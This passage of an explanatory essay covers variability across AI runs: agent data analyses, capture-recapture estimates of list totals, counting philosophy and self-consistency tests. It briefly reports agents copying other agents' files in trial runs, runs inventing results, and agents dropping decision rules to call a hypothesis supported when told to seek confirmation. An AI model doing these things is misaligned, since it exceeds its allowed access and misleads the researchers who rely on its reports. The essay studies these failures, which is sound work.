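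The wording of the six questions never changed, so "market efficiency" was no better defined after the agents had read the top reports than before. Someone who saw only the final versions could easily have concluded that the agents agreed because the question was clear, when they had imitated the same reports. Agreement between runs is evidence about a task only if the runs were independent. Agents can also copy one another without the researchers intending it. In trial runs where the agents could reach one another's files, some found and copied other agents' results, so Gao and Xiao isolated them in the main experiment.

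### A fixed target with an open method

If loose questions cause spread, stating exactly what to estimate should reduce it. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) did this before their agents began work on three datasets: the soccer data, an experiment on whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and a long-running survey of American voters. For the experiment, the agents had to report the ratio of average completion times with and without AI, using a specified type of average and comparing each programmer's tasks with one another.

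They made 4,946 runs with four models. An AI auditor read the full record of each run and accepted 3,303 (67%), rejecting those that invented results, estimated the wrong quantity or failed to report uncertainty properly. The accepted runs still differed widely. The agents used the voter survey to test whether the policy views of people who watch more television news match their ideology more or less closely. Their estimates ranged from negative to positive, and they had chosen different control variables, types of regression and ways to combine survey years.

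Two analysts who agree on the estimand, meaning exactly what they want to know, still have to choose a method, including how to treat missing answers and whether to exclude extreme values.

A target that looks fixed may also be incompletely defined. For the soccer data, the agents had to report an "adjusted" difference in the risk of a red card, but the summary of the task doesn't list what to adjust for. Adjusting for position gives the difference between players in the same position, which is not the same quantity as the difference between players in general. Some of the variation that Bertran and colleagues attribute to method may therefore be variation in the target.

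They also told some agents to approach the hypothesis as sceptics, some to approach it as believers, and some to search for the analysis that supported it most strongly. Agents given the most confirmation-seeking instructions judged the hypothesis supported more often than those given the sceptical ones, by 34 percentage points for the voter survey and 66 for the programming experiment. Auditing narrowed this gap but didn't close it, even though the auditor rejected 57% of the most confirmation-seeking runs and only 21% of the sceptical ones.

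These gaps show how easily a user can steer an analysis, but they don't measure the spread between identical runs. An instruction to find the most favourable result changes the task definition, because it changes what counts as a good answer. Sceptics and believers, who differed only in what they expected to find, reached fairly similar conclusions.

Adding detail about the method seems to reduce the spread more. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one of the 29 teams in the original soccer study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The estimates clustered around that team's result, so the details missing from its description evidently made little difference. However, this was only one team's analysis, and the estimates might have varied more with a less thorough description.

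Alizadeh and colleagues ran a stricter version of this test. They asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to reproduce 72 published figures from an earlier study of immigration and social policy. With only a description of the methods, the agents got the direction and statistical significance right for 69% and 78% of the figures but matched hardly any exactly. With the original code, they matched every figure except one that was misprinted in the published table.

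Supplying the code removes the opportunity for both mistakes and choices, so the perfect match doesn't by itself show that the description was at fault. The figures the agents missed are better evidence. Alizadeh and colleagues traced the persistent differences to four decisions about the data that the published article and its supplement didn't mention. One was how to group educational qualifications from different survey years into three categories. Another was how to handle the value 999,996, which the survey used to mark people who hadn't stated their income. The agents made these decisions differently from run to run, which changed the number of people in an analysis by up to about 1,000.

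Even a complete method can leave the conclusion open. Alizadeh and colleagues also had each agent test the immigration hypothesis 20 times with ordinary instructions and 20 times with an added instruction to select the results that best fit it. With the added instruction, Claude Code's estimates barely changed, but it concluded that the hypothesis was supported in 18 runs, up from 2. Codex reached that conclusion in only 5 runs, up from 3.

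The hypothesis didn't specify how many estimates had to be negative, or how clearly, for it to count as supported. Under ordinary instructions, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans included an explicit rule, such as requiring at least four of six estimates to be negative and statistically significant. With the added instruction, 12 plans had no rule, and at least 10 of those runs concluded that the hypothesis was supported. Someone who compared only the estimates would have missed the change, because the runs differed in how they interpreted the same kind of numbers.

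## Lists without a fixed end, and how a total is extrapolated from several runs

When runs produce lists, there is more to compare than when each run ends in a single number. Anyone with several lists can see which names recur and which turn up only once. Statisticians who count animals use this kind of overlap to estimate how many they have missed, and the same arithmetic works on lists of countries or breads. The result is an *extrapolated total*, the number of items calculated from the overlap between the lists of several runs. (A stated total, the number a model gives when someone asks how many there are, is a separate kind of evidence.)

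If a task has a completion boundary, new runs should eventually stop producing new items, and the extrapolated total should settle. Without a boundary, runs may keep producing new items indefinitely. Several other things can also make the total settle or climb, so it is not a direct test of whether a list has an end.

### Two lists and their overlap

The simplest method, called Lincoln–Petersen, needs only two samples. A biologist catches some fish, marks them and puts them back, then catches a second batch. If 20% of the second batch carry marks, the first batch was probably about 20% of all the fish in the lake. With lists, a name on the first list counts as marked. If the lists have $n_1$ and $n_2$ names and share $n_{12}$ of them, the estimated total is

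$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{n_{12}}$$

If two lists each name 45 European countries and share 44 of them, the estimated total is $45 \times 45/44$, or about 46. If two lists each name 30 breads and share only 5, the estimated total is $30 \times 30/5$, or 180.

The method assumes that every item is equally likely to appear, but language models list familiar names more often than rare ones. Suppose every list of 30 breads includes the same 20 familiar ones, and the model picks the other ten at random from 1,000 rarer ones. Two such lists will share about 20 names, so the formula gives a total of about 45, although the model is drawing on 1,020.

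### Names that appear only once

With more than two runs, better methods are available, and they rely on the names that only one run listed. *Coverage*, as *On species richness and rarefaction* defines it, is the probability that the next individual observed belongs to a species already found. The Good–Turing estimate of coverage is

$$\hat{C} = 1 - \frac{Q_1}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of mentions across all the lists, and $Q_1$ is the number of names that appear in only one run. When a name appears in only one run, its mention would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. The share of such mentions therefore estimates the chance that one more mention would be new.

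Coverage doesn't give a total. For that, ecologists often use an estimator called Chao2, which Anne Chao derived in 1987 and which Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, review. For $m$ runs that have listed $S_{\text{obs}}$ different names, it is

$$\hat{S} = S_{\text{obs}} + \frac{m-1}{m} \times \frac{Q_1^2}{2Q_2}$$

where $Q_2$ is the number of names that appear in exactly two runs. The second term estimates how many names no run has listed yet.

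Suppose an AI system lists European countries ten times and breads ten times. Every list of countries has the same 44 names plus one more, which varies. Most breads appear on only one or two lists, and 30 appear on four lists each.

| | Countries of Europe | Types of bread |
|---|---|---|
| Names per list | 45 | 30 |
| Mentions in ten runs | 450 | 300 |
| Different names seen | 50 | 180 |
| Names in one run only ($Q_1$) | 2 | 120 |
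| Names in exactly two runs ($Q_2$) | 4 | 30 |
| Coverage | 99.6% | 60% |
| Extrapolated total | 50.5 | 396 |

For Europe, the added term is $0.9 \times 4/8$, or 0.45, so the ten runs seem to have found everything. For bread, it is $0.9 \times 14{,}400/60$, or 216, so more names are missing than have appeared. An eleventh list of breads should contain about 12 new names (40% of 30). A new country should turn up about once in five lists.

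The added term comes from assuming that all the rare breads have the same chance $p$ of appearing in a run. Write $r$ for the odds, $p/(1-p)$, and $Q_0$ for the number of breads that no run has listed. The binomial formula then gives the average relationships

$$Q_1 = m\,r\,Q_0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad Q_2 = \frac{m-1}{2}\,r\,Q_1$$

The second equation gives $r$ from the two numbers we can observe, and the first then gives $Q_0$. In the bread case $r$ is $60/1{,}080$, or about 0.056, so each rare bread has roughly a 1 in 19 chance of appearing in a run. Dividing 120 by $10 \times 0.056$ gives the 216 missing breads.

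If some of the rare breads are rarer than others, the true number is higher than the estimate, as Chao proved with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Chao2 is therefore a lower bound, meaning that with large enough samples it doesn't, on average, exceed the true total. The 396 in the table means "probably at least about 396", and only if the method's assumptions hold.

### What the calculation assumes

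Chao and Colwell describe a model in which the number of species is fixed and each species has its own chance of detection, which is the same in every sample. The samples must also be independent. The model applies to lists only if every run draws on the same set of items (a closed population), the counting rule is fixed and the runs are independent.

For a language model, the population is everything the model would ever list for that prompt. It may leave out real breads and include breads that don't exist. It also may not be closed. If the model interprets "types of bread" as broad families in one run and includes regional specialities in another, the runs draw on different sets, and the formula returns a single total for the mixture.

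*Estimating the size of a hidden finite set* (Cheng, Eck and Crawford, 2018), a review of methods for counting hidden populations, separates two situations. In one, researchers take more and more samples from a set of fixed size. In the other, the set grows along with the sample, and the same estimator can behave very differently. Asking a model for ever longer lists of breads may be closer to the second situation, because once it has used up the obvious names it can start to split one type into several.

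The counting rule has a large effect on the extrapolated total because the formula squares $Q_1$. Suppose someone decides that 60 of the 120 breads that appeared once are varieties, such as "seeded rye", of breads that at least three runs listed. The number of types seen falls from 180 to 120, and the added term falls from 216 to 54. The extrapolated total is then 174 instead of 396, although the lists haven't changed.

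Independence fails when a run can see earlier results. If the second run gets the first list and an instruction not to repeat anything, the lists won't overlap, and Lincoln–Petersen divides by zero. If it copies the first list instead, the estimated total equals the length of that list, and neither result is evidence about bread.

Even when all three assumptions roughly hold, the total may not measure what it seems to. In the Europe case, suppose the six rare names are all disputed members, such as Turkey and Kosovo. Chao2 treats them as countries that the runs had trouble finding, so it gives the same result as it would for six undisputed members that most runs had overlooked. But a model that leaves out Turkey has probably drawn Europe's border differently rather than forgotten Turkey. The coverage of 99.6% suggests that the list is practically complete, even though it is still unsettled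 whether the list should have 44 entries or 50.

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count bird species. Khalighifar, Jiménez and colleagues (2020), in *Inventory statistics meet big data*, examined about 12 million records from Cape May, New Jersey, a site popular with birdwatchers. The records cover 436 species, and some of the rarest, such as the budgerigar, were probably escaped pets. Others may be vagrants, wild birds far outside their normal range. A vagrant really was there, so whether it counts depends on how the inventory defines the local bird life, which more birdwatching can't settle.

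### Totals that level off and totals that keep climbing

One total from ten runs can't show whether a list has an end, but a series of totals might. The table below compares two more invented models. The first draws on exactly 1,200 breads, of which 200 each have a 10% chance of appearing in a run and 1,000 each have a 0.1% chance. The second has no end, because each of its lists has the same 27 familiar breads and three new ones that never appear again. The figures for the first model are expected values.

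| Runs | 1,200 breads: seen | 1,200 breads: extrapolated total | No end: seen | No end: extrapolated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 140 | 229 | 57 | 449 |
| 100 | 295 | 1,140 | 327 | about 44,700 |
| 1,000 | 832 | 1,200 | 3,027 | about 4.5 million |

(In the endless case no bread appears in exactly two runs, so these totals use the version of Chao2 for $Q_2 = 0$, which replaces $Q_1^2/2Q_2$ with $Q_1(Q_1-1)/2$.)

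The estimated total eventually levels off if the list has a fixed boundary and keeps climbing if it doesn't. But the first model's total also rises fivefold between 10 and 100 runs, so someone who stopped there could easily conclude that the list had no end. It rises because Chao2 is a lower bound, and ten runs include almost none of the 1,000 rare breads.

*Estimating T-cell repertoire diversity*, a study of methods for counting the different kinds of immune cell in a body, applied Chao2 to real data on a virus and on microbes. Here too, the estimates varied with sample size, even though the set in a biological sample is usually known to be finite.

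Coverage gives some extra help. In the endless case it is 90% at every stage, since 3 names in every 30 are always new. For the model with 1,200 breads it rises from 58% to 96% and then 98%. Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes (2026), in *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion*, prove that the Good–Turing estimate is accurate for large samples even if the number of species is infinite. They cite a sharper bound by Herbert Robbins, under which the typical error after 300 independent observations is at most about 6 percentage points. (Names on one list aren't quite independent, since a list rarely repeats itself.)

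We can estimate how often the next name will be new without knowing whether the list has an end. Coverage that stops rising well short of 100% is better evidence that the list has no end than a climbing total is. But coverage that approaches 100% doesn't prove that the list ends, because infinitely many extremely rare names could remain.

An estimated total can also start rising again after it has levelled off. Khalighifar and colleagues simulated a site with 100 species, and the Chao2 estimate settled at the correct number after about 150 days of observation. They then added ten false species to represent misidentified birds, each about a millionth as abundant as the average real species. The estimate again settled at 100 at first, but it drifted upwards once the samples covered several hundred days, because every real species had appeared many times and only the errors were still rare.

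A language model could produce the same pattern. Suppose that in 1,000 runs every real or disputed European country appears at least three times, while 20 wrong entries appear once each and one appears twice. Chao2 would add about 200 unlisted countries ($0.999 \times 400/2$), and the climb would come entirely from the model's errors.

The opposite mistake is also possible, since a model may keep giving the same few answers to an open-ended request. One experiment in the next part found an extreme example.

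### How many theorems does a model know?

In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) used this kind of extrapolation to estimate how much language models know, including how many mathematical theorems. With their method, KnowSum, they ask a model for the same kind of list thousands of times, remove entries for things that don't exist, merge entries that mean the same thing, and estimate how many new entries would appear if the requests continued.

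For theorems, they made 30,000 requests for 20 theorems each. They counted an entry only if it appeared on Wikipedia or one of two mathematical reference sites, and they treated two names as the same theorem if both led to the same page. For diseases, they made 3,000 requests for 50 each and checked the names against the Human Disease Ontology, a register that gives every disease an identification number. They also tried a narrow and a wide version of each category. The narrow rule for theorems accepted only names containing the word "theorem", while the wide one also accepted eleven other words, such as "lemma", "law" and "conjecture".

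These are the results for five of the nine models, with the number of items seen followed by the extrapolated total.

| Model | Theorems, narrow rule | Theorems, wide rule | All human diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-V3-70B | 1,432 → 1,706 | 2,289 → 2,645 | 1,777 → 7,564 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 868 → 1,064 | 1,266 → 1,703 | 523 → 706 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 → 1,189 | 974 → 2,410 | 589 → 1,096 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 → 201 | 147 → 293 | 213 → 686 |
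| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 → 241 | 162 → 203 | 193 → 752 |

The wide rule doubled ChatGPT-4o's total for theorems and raised ChatGPT-3.5's by 60%. Li and colleagues emphasise that extrapolation can also change the ranking. ChatGPT-3.5 listed more theorems than ChatGPT-4o, but a larger share of ChatGPT-4o's were rare, so ChatGPT-4o had the higher extrapolated total.

DeepSeek-V3's total was 241 under the narrow rule but 203 under the wide rule. A true count could not be lower under the wide rule, which accepts everything the narrow rule accepts. Across the nine models and both subjects, the wide rule gave the smaller total in 3 of 18 comparisons.

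The likely cause is how far the method extrapolates. KnowSum predicts how many unseen items would appear in 100 times as many further requests, using a weighted sum of the numbers of items that appeared once, twice, three times and so on. In one of the settings that Li and colleagues used, each item seen once adds about 5.8 to the estimate, each item seen twice subtracts about 14.3, and each item seen three times adds about 19. A few extra items in one of these groups can therefore change the total substantially. Chatterjee and colleagues describe the same weakness in an older, unsmoothed version of this estimator, whose errors can become very large when the prediction covers at least as much new data as the original sample.

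Li and colleagues tested their method by hiding part of the data and predicting how many new theorems the hidden part contained. The predictions were close, but the hidden part was at most three times as large as the visible part. The test supports short extrapolations much better than hundredfold ones.

KnowSum estimates how many different items a model would produce under a particular prompt, so "knowledge" also seems the wrong name for what its totals measure. An extrapolated total of 201 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, against 1,331 for a LLaMA model with three billion parameters, can hardly mean that the small model knows more mathematics. Models often repeated familiar entries such as the Pythagorean theorem and asthma, some much more than others. Clearer instructions and requests for more items at a time also raised the totals.

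For the same reason, different totals from different models are weak evidence that a category is vague. The register of diseases was the same for all nine models and has 11,872 entries, but the models' totals ranged from 306 to 7,564.

A register like this allows coverage to be measured without extrapolation. LLaMA-V3-70B listed 1,777 of the 11,872 diseases, or 15%. Any test of exhaustive search needs a fixed list of this kind to calculate what share of the answers a run found. The list defines in advance what a complete answer contains, so any entry missing from a run's answer counts as an omission.

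In another experiment, Li and colleagues made 1,000 requests for an invented job that the model might find appealing if it could dream like a human. The request doesn't limit the possible answers. After grouping responses with similar meanings, they found 770 different jobs from the three-billion-parameter LLaMA model, with an extrapolated total of 3,386. DeepSeek-V3 produced 7, with an extrapolated total of 10, which is the same semantic collapse that affected short programs. Someone who had only DeepSeek-V3's answers might think that the request had a short list of correct answers and that the model had already given most of them.

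Their method suits named items that can be checked against a register. Li's talk *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) lists open questions, including what to do when the total grows over time and how to decide whether an abstract item, such as a mathematical technique, has appeared only once. The second question again requires a counting rule, because $Q_1$ has no definite value without one.

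### How many product ideas are in the pool?

There is no complete list of ideas for new products. In *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024) asked GPT-4 for products that would appeal to American college students and cost less than about $50. To find out how quickly the model would run out of new ideas, they had it generate around 1,200 in one session, and repeated this five times for each of two prompts. One prompt was a plain request, and in the other they told the model to draft short titles first and then make them bolder and more different from one another.

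About 13.8% of the ideas were repeats with the plain prompt, and 11.7% with the stepwise one. They estimated the size of each pool with an equation from earlier research on human ideas:

$$U = T\left(1 - e^{-N/T}\right)$$

$N$ is the number of ideas generated, $U$ is the number of different ideas, and $T$ is the size of the pool. With 1,200 ideas and 11.7% repeats, $U$ is about 1,060, and solving for $T$ gives about 4,700. The reported pool for the plain prompt is about 3,700 ideas.

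To decide which ideas were repeats, the researchers used software that turns each description into a list of numbers and compares the lists. The resulting score, called *cosine similarity*, is 1 for identical texts and lower for less similar ones. After some testing, they treated two ideas as the same if the score was 0.8 or higher. Two sewing kits for quick repairs scored 0.82 and counted as one idea. A gel seat cushion and a memory-foam seat cushion scored 0.74 and counted as two, although the researchers describe that pair as "almost identical".

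A lower threshold would merge the cushions and many other pairs. If it doubled the repeat rate for the plain prompt to 27.6%, the equation would give a pool of about 1,750 ideas, less than half the published figure, from the same 1,200 descriptions. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that other thresholds and similarity measures would give different results. They also point out that the estimate covers only the ideas a particular prompting technique can reach, not all possible ideas.

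Two further problems push the estimate in opposite directions. The first is that the equation assumes every idea in the pool is equally likely, which is far from true. In a sample of about 1,200 ideas from across the study, a collapsible laundry hamper and a portable smoothie maker appeared 30 times each. If 3,700 ideas were equally likely, a given idea would appear about once in every three samples of that size. Unequal chances produce extra repeats, which make the pool look smaller than it is.

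On the other hand, the model could see its earlier ideas while it wrote new ones, so it probably avoided some repeats, which makes the pool look too large. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, a later study by Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), suggests that the effect could be considerable. It scored sets of ideas by how much the ideas differed from one another. Ideas from an ordinary GPT-4o prompt scored 0.679, while ideas from independent GPT-4o sessions scored 0.452. Independent runs, which the formulas require, would therefore probably have produced more repeats and a smaller estimate of the pool.

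In the later study, Terwiesch and colleagues also measured the distance from each of 200 human ideas to the most similar AI idea. The average distance fell from 0.546 with 100 AI ideas to 0.478 with 1,000, and it was still falling. But for the human idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell only from 0.762 to 0.711. The model may therefore never produce some human ideas, however often it runs. A total extrapolated from its runs would not include those ideas, even if that total levelled off perfectly.

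The pool also changes with the prompt. When Terwiesch and colleagues gave the model random personas, the variety score rose to 0.757, close to the human ideas' 0.773. So the question of how many product ideas GPT-4o has is incomplete until someone specifies the prompt and the rule for telling ideas apart.

### Recommendation lists in narrow and wide markets

Requests for recommendations are a more everyday example. Rand Fishkin of SparkToro, a marketing research company, and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe, a startup that tracks AI answers, had about 600 volunteers run 12 prompts through ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports 2,961 requests, or roughly 80 for each prompt on each system. Both companies have a commercial interest in how people measure AI recommendations.

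According to Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time*, two answers to the same prompt named the same brands less than once in 100 times, and named them in the same order about once in 1,000. Some answers named two or three options and others more than ten, so the prompts evidently left the length open.

Exact matches are rare even when lists are fairly stable, so the headline figure makes the lists sound less consistent than they were. Suppose a market has ten brands, and each appears in 80% of answers independently of the others. Two answers will both include or both omit any one brand 68% of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$), but they will match on all ten only 2% of the time ($0.68^{10}$). In the actual data, some hospitals, agencies and consumer brands appeared in 60% to 90% of the answers to a given kind of request.

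Narrow categories gave steadier lists. Answers clustered around a few familiar names for regional service providers and specialised business software, but varied much more for novels and creative agencies. This fits the idea that a clearer boundary reduces spread, but a narrow market also has fewer candidates, and a model choosing five names out of eight will repeat itself more than one choosing five out of 8,000. Recommendations are also a selection, so a list of five good novels can be a complete answer, and a different five from the next run needn't mean that either run missed anything.

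To separate the effect of a category's size from that of a vague boundary, we need a large category with a fixed boundary, such as the disease register. LLaMA-V3-70B kept naming new diseases from one run to the next, and after 3,000 requests it had listed an estimated 23% of the diseases it could name. A long list can therefore vary widely from run to run even when a register determines whether each entry belongs.

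## What the spread of estimated totals says about a model's concepts

Li and colleagues used 30,000 requests per model to extrapolate a total for theorems. Asking the model directly how many theorems, or how many types of bread, there are takes far fewer requests. The model seems to have a settled idea of what a type of bread is if its estimates across ten runs are all about 200, but not if they range from 40 to 2,000.

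The argument behind that impression is that counting requires a rule, and a model that applies one rule in every run should arrive at similar totals. If the totals differ widely, the rule has probably changed between runs. Philosophers have given good reasons to think that counting requires a rule. The assumption that one rule produces similar totals is shakier, because a model can have the rule but lack the information needed to get the total right. It can also reliably give the right total without having the rule.

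### A number needs a kind of thing to count

The same object can be one deck or 52 cards, so "How many?" has no answer until someone says what to count. Gottlob Frege made this point in 1884. Philosophers now call a term a *sortal* if it supplies a way of counting, as "book" and "horse" do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sortals*, Peter Strawson popularized the word, writing in 1959 that a sortal gives "a principle for distinguishing and counting" individual things. "Red" is not a sortal, and most philosophers would also exclude "thing" and "object".

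In logic, the claim that there are exactly two Gs looks like this:

$$\exists x\,\exists y\,\big[Gx \land Gy \land x \neq y \land \forall z\,(Gz \rightarrow z = x \lor z = y)\big]$$

In words, there is a G, there is a different G, and any G is one of those two. Checking the claim requires knowing what counts as a G and when one G is the same as another. Location usually answers the second question for horses, since horses in separate places are different horses, but it can't for types of bread, which have no location.

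Even a clear idea of each item may not be enough to settle the total. David Wiggins observed that the Pope's crown is made of crowns, so there is no definite number of crowns on the Pope's head, although we can tell one crown from another. Types of bread have the same problem. Flatbread is a type of bread, and so are naan and pitta, which are both flatbreads. That makes one, two or three types, depending on which levels we count.

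Hilary Putnam used a more extreme example, a world that contains three individuals. On an ordinary count, it has three objects. But some Polish logicians held that any two things have a sum, which is also an object, so they would count seven: the three individuals, the sum of each pair, and the sum of all three. With $n$ individuals the count is $2^n - 1$, so ten individuals make 1,023 objects. Putnam concluded that the number of objects depends on which language we choose.

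Raatikainen (2001), in *Putnam, Languages and Worlds*, objects that a language doesn't bring sums into existence. Two people can share the vocabulary of sums while one of them denies that any exist, so counting seven objects requires assuming that sums exist, not just using a different language. This objection matters for whether both answers can be correct, but it makes little difference to someone reading a model's totals, because on either view the number depends on a rule that the question "How many objects?" doesn't supply. Putnam accepted that once we choose a rule, there is a right answer to find.

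Experts sometimes change a counting rule deliberately. Audubon's *Bird Names & Taxonomy* reports that the 2026 revisions by the American Ornithological Society and eBird split Willets and Marsh Wrens. A split raises the official number of species, although the birds are the same.

### A measure of spread

Stated totals are easiest to compare as ratios. A run that says 80 disagrees with a run that says 40 about as much as 2,000 disagrees with 1,000. A suitable measure is therefore the standard deviation of the logarithms of the totals:

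$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\ln N_i - \overline{\ln N}\right)^2}$$

Here $N_i$ is the total from run $i$, $m$ is the number of runs, and $\overline{\ln N}$ is the average of the logarithms. Taking $e^s$ gives the approximate factor by which a typical total differs from the middle of the set. These are two invented examples.

| Request | Totals from five runs | $s$ | Typical factor |
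|---|---|---|---|
| Countries of Europe | 48, 50, 50, 51, 52 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| Types of bread | 40, 90, 250, 600, 2,000 | 1.54 | 4.7 |

On this scale, the middle of the bread totals is about 255. Dividing and multiplying that by 4.7 gives a typical range of roughly 55 to 1,200.

Five runs are enough to tell these two requests apart, but too few for a precise figure. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the bread factor is 2.5 to 84. With the same $s$ from 20 runs, it would be about 3.2 to 9.5.

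The typical factor can also be small when a model switches between rules for what to count. The United Nations has 193 member states, and adding its two observer states, the Vatican and Palestine, makes 195. If half the runs answer "How many countries are there?" with 193 and half with 195, the typical factor is only 1.005, even though the model has used two different rules. The totals themselves are therefore worth checking as well as the summary.

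### People with a concept but no fixed total

People also change their minds about what belongs in a category. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked 30 students 540 questions about category membership, such as whether an apple is a fruit, and repeated the questions about a month later. The students agreed with one another, and with their own earlier answers, about clear cases, such as that chairs are furniture and cucumbers are not. For intermediate cases, such as whether bookends are furniture, they disagreed with one another and often contradicted themselves. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories have no clear boundaries.

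Many items are borderline. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* describes an experiment in which people barely accepted sinks as kitchen utensils and barely excluded sponges. They also barely accepted seaweed as a vegetable and barely excluded tomatoes.

It would be odd to say that these people had no concept of furniture or vegetables, so inconsistency at the edge of a category isn't enough to show that a model lacks a concept. Such inconsistency also has little effect on totals when the borderline judgments are independent, because the changes mostly cancel out. Suppose a list has 40 clear pieces of furniture and 20 borderline ones, and someone accepts each borderline item half the time, independently of the others. The total averages 50 with a standard deviation of about 2.2, which is a typical factor of 1.05. If the person instead accepts all 20 borderline items on lenient days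 and none on strict days, the total is either 60 or 40, and the factor rises to about 1.2.

A factor of 4.7 is far larger than either. A change of counting rule could produce a factor that large only if it affected very many items at once, for example if some runs counted broad families of bread and others counted every regional variety.

The level of detail can remain open even when the items are quite stable. The philosopher Brian Weatherson used a topic model, a program that sorts texts by their vocabulary, to divide articles from philosophy journals into topics. The user has to choose the number of topics. In *Two Refinements*, Weatherson describes starting with 60 and adding more, expecting a number in the low seventies to be best. Instead, the models kept improving past that point by the standards Weatherson had set in advance. The final version has 90 topics, but 96 or 100 weren't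 clearly worse, and Weatherson calls stopping at 90 "somewhat arbitrary".

Most of the old topics remained each time, though. With the same random starting point, a model with one more topic usually had a match for each existing one, with a correlation above 0.99. The program had a consistent way of dividing up philosophy despite the different totals of 60, 90 and 100, but nothing in the articles determined how fine the divisions should be.

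### A clear rule and an unknown number

A wide spread can also come from ignorance. Suppose a model estimates the number of acoustic pianos in Chicago by multiplying five independent guesses, such as the number of households and the share that own a piano. Suppose too that each guess typically varies by a factor of 2 between runs. Independent errors add up as squares on the logarithmic scale, so the typical factor for the result is

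$$e^{\sqrt{5}\,\ln 2} \approx 4.7$$

This spread is the same as for the invented bread totals, although pianos are easy to recognise and tell apart. The measure can't distinguish a model that has no fixed idea of what counts as a type of bread from one that knows exactly what a piano is but has to guess how many there are.

Scientists' estimates of the number of species on Earth show something similar. Julian Caley, Rebecca Fisher and Kerrie Mengersen reviewed six decades of them in 2014 and found that they hadn't converged and their uncertainty hadn't shrunk, according to the Australian Institute of Marine Science's *Estimating the diversity of life* (2014). The estimates ranged from half a million to over 10 million, and Scientific American's *Are We Any Closer to Knowing How Many Species There Are* mentions guesses as high as 100 million. A follow-up by Fisher, O'Leary and colleagues,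 *Species Richness on Coral Reefs and the Pursuit of Convergent Global Estimates* (2015), still called global estimates highly uncertain.

Disagreement among biologists about where one species ends and another begins probably explains little of a 200-fold range. Biologists had catalogued only about 1.5 million species, so most of any large estimate is extrapolation. Caley told Scientific American that researchers had used many different methods and rarely built on earlier results.

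Researchers also disagree about whether the estimates failed to converge. Nigel Stork, who co-authored an estimate of 2 to 8 million, replied that they do converge if "sheer guesses" are left out. *Estimating global species richness using symbolic data meta-analysis* (2017) criticises the statistics in the 2014 review, which replaced each range with its midpoint and so assumed that the uncertainty was symmetrical. The midpoint of 2 to 8 million is 5 million, but on a logarithmic scale the middle is 4 million.

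The closest evidence for language models comes from *OpenEstimate*, in which Renda, Ross and Andreas asked six models to estimate 178 statistics derived from datasets on jobs, company finance and health. One example is the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and a blood mercury level within a given range. Such a question leaves little room for interpretation, and the answer can be calculated from the data but is unlikely to appear in a model's training text.

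The models' estimates were about as accurate as estimates from five random records in the dataset. OpenAI's o4-mini came closer to the true value than a five-record sample did for 74% of the health statistics but only 37% of the job statistics. So a model's estimate can be poor even when the question is precise.

Asking the models how sure they are doesn't solve the problem. Renda and colleagues had each model give a probability distribution, and the distribution's width was a weak guide to the model's accuracy. For the finance statistics, even the best models needed a margin of three standard deviations to cover 80% of the true values, while a well-calibrated bell curve would need about 1.3. The experiment used models from 2025 or earlier. It measured the uncertainty they reported, so it doesn't show how much their answers would vary between runs.

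### A fixed number without a rule

The opposite case is a memorised figure. Most models will give 206 as the number of bones in an adult human in every run, because that figure appears in many textbooks. A model could repeat it without having any rule for counting bones. It might, for example, be inconsistent about whether to count the small extra bones some people have in their hands and feet.

Training can also make a narrow spread less informative. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) examined *semantic calibration*, which roughly means that a model gives answers with the same meaning about as often as those answers are correct. Base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants, had this property across question-answering tasks. Reinforcement learning for following instructions systematically broke it, and so did having the model reason step by step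 before answering. People mostly use models with that extra training, so ten identical totals from a chatbot needn't mean the total is likely to be right.

### Whether a model accepts its own examples

The items are a better test than the total. If a model has one idea of what belongs in a category, it should recognise its own examples as members.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this with concepts such as slant rhyme, in which words almost rhyme. The researchers asked a model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked the same model in a separate query whether its answer fitted the concept. A model with a wrong concept can still be consistent if it is wrong in the same way both times.

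The score was twice the rate of disagreement, so 0 meant perfect consistency and 1 meant consistency no better than guessing. Scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.64 across models, concepts and subject areas. At 0.64, the model contradicted itself 32% of the time.

In *Seriously Testing LLMs*, the software tester James Bach (2025) applies the same idea to whole lists. The tester has a model extract every item of some kind from a text, repeats this at least ten times, and then asks the model many times whether each item on any of the lists is in the text. A consistent model would produce identical lists and answer yes every time it was asked about a listed item. The method needs no answer key because it compares the model only with itself.

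In one experiment, Bach gave four models a text with recipes for pumpkin pie, French onion soup, apple pie and beef Wellington, and asked for the ingredients of the apple pie. Bach's first measure is the *miss rate*:

$$\text{miss rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{mentions in all the lists}}{\text{different items} \times \text{runs}}$$

The figure is 0% if every run lists the same items and 90% if each of ten runs lists one item that no other run has. With the invented lists in the previous section, it would be 10% for European countries and 83% for breads.

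A model can have a high miss rate without making mistakes. Bach considers any total from 12 to 14 ingredients defensible, because "butter" may be the same item as "unsalted butter", and the two apple varieties the recipe suggests could be separate entries. Suppose five runs list "apples", five list "Granny Smith" and "Honeycrisp" instead, and all ten list the same 12 other ingredients. The miss rate is then $1 - 135/150$, or 10%, although every list is reasonable.

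The other measure, *repudiation*, is how often the model says that an ingredient it listed isn't in the recipe. Across 6,310 prompts, the models behaved very differently:

- GPT-4.1 kept to the apple pie and never disowned an ingredient.
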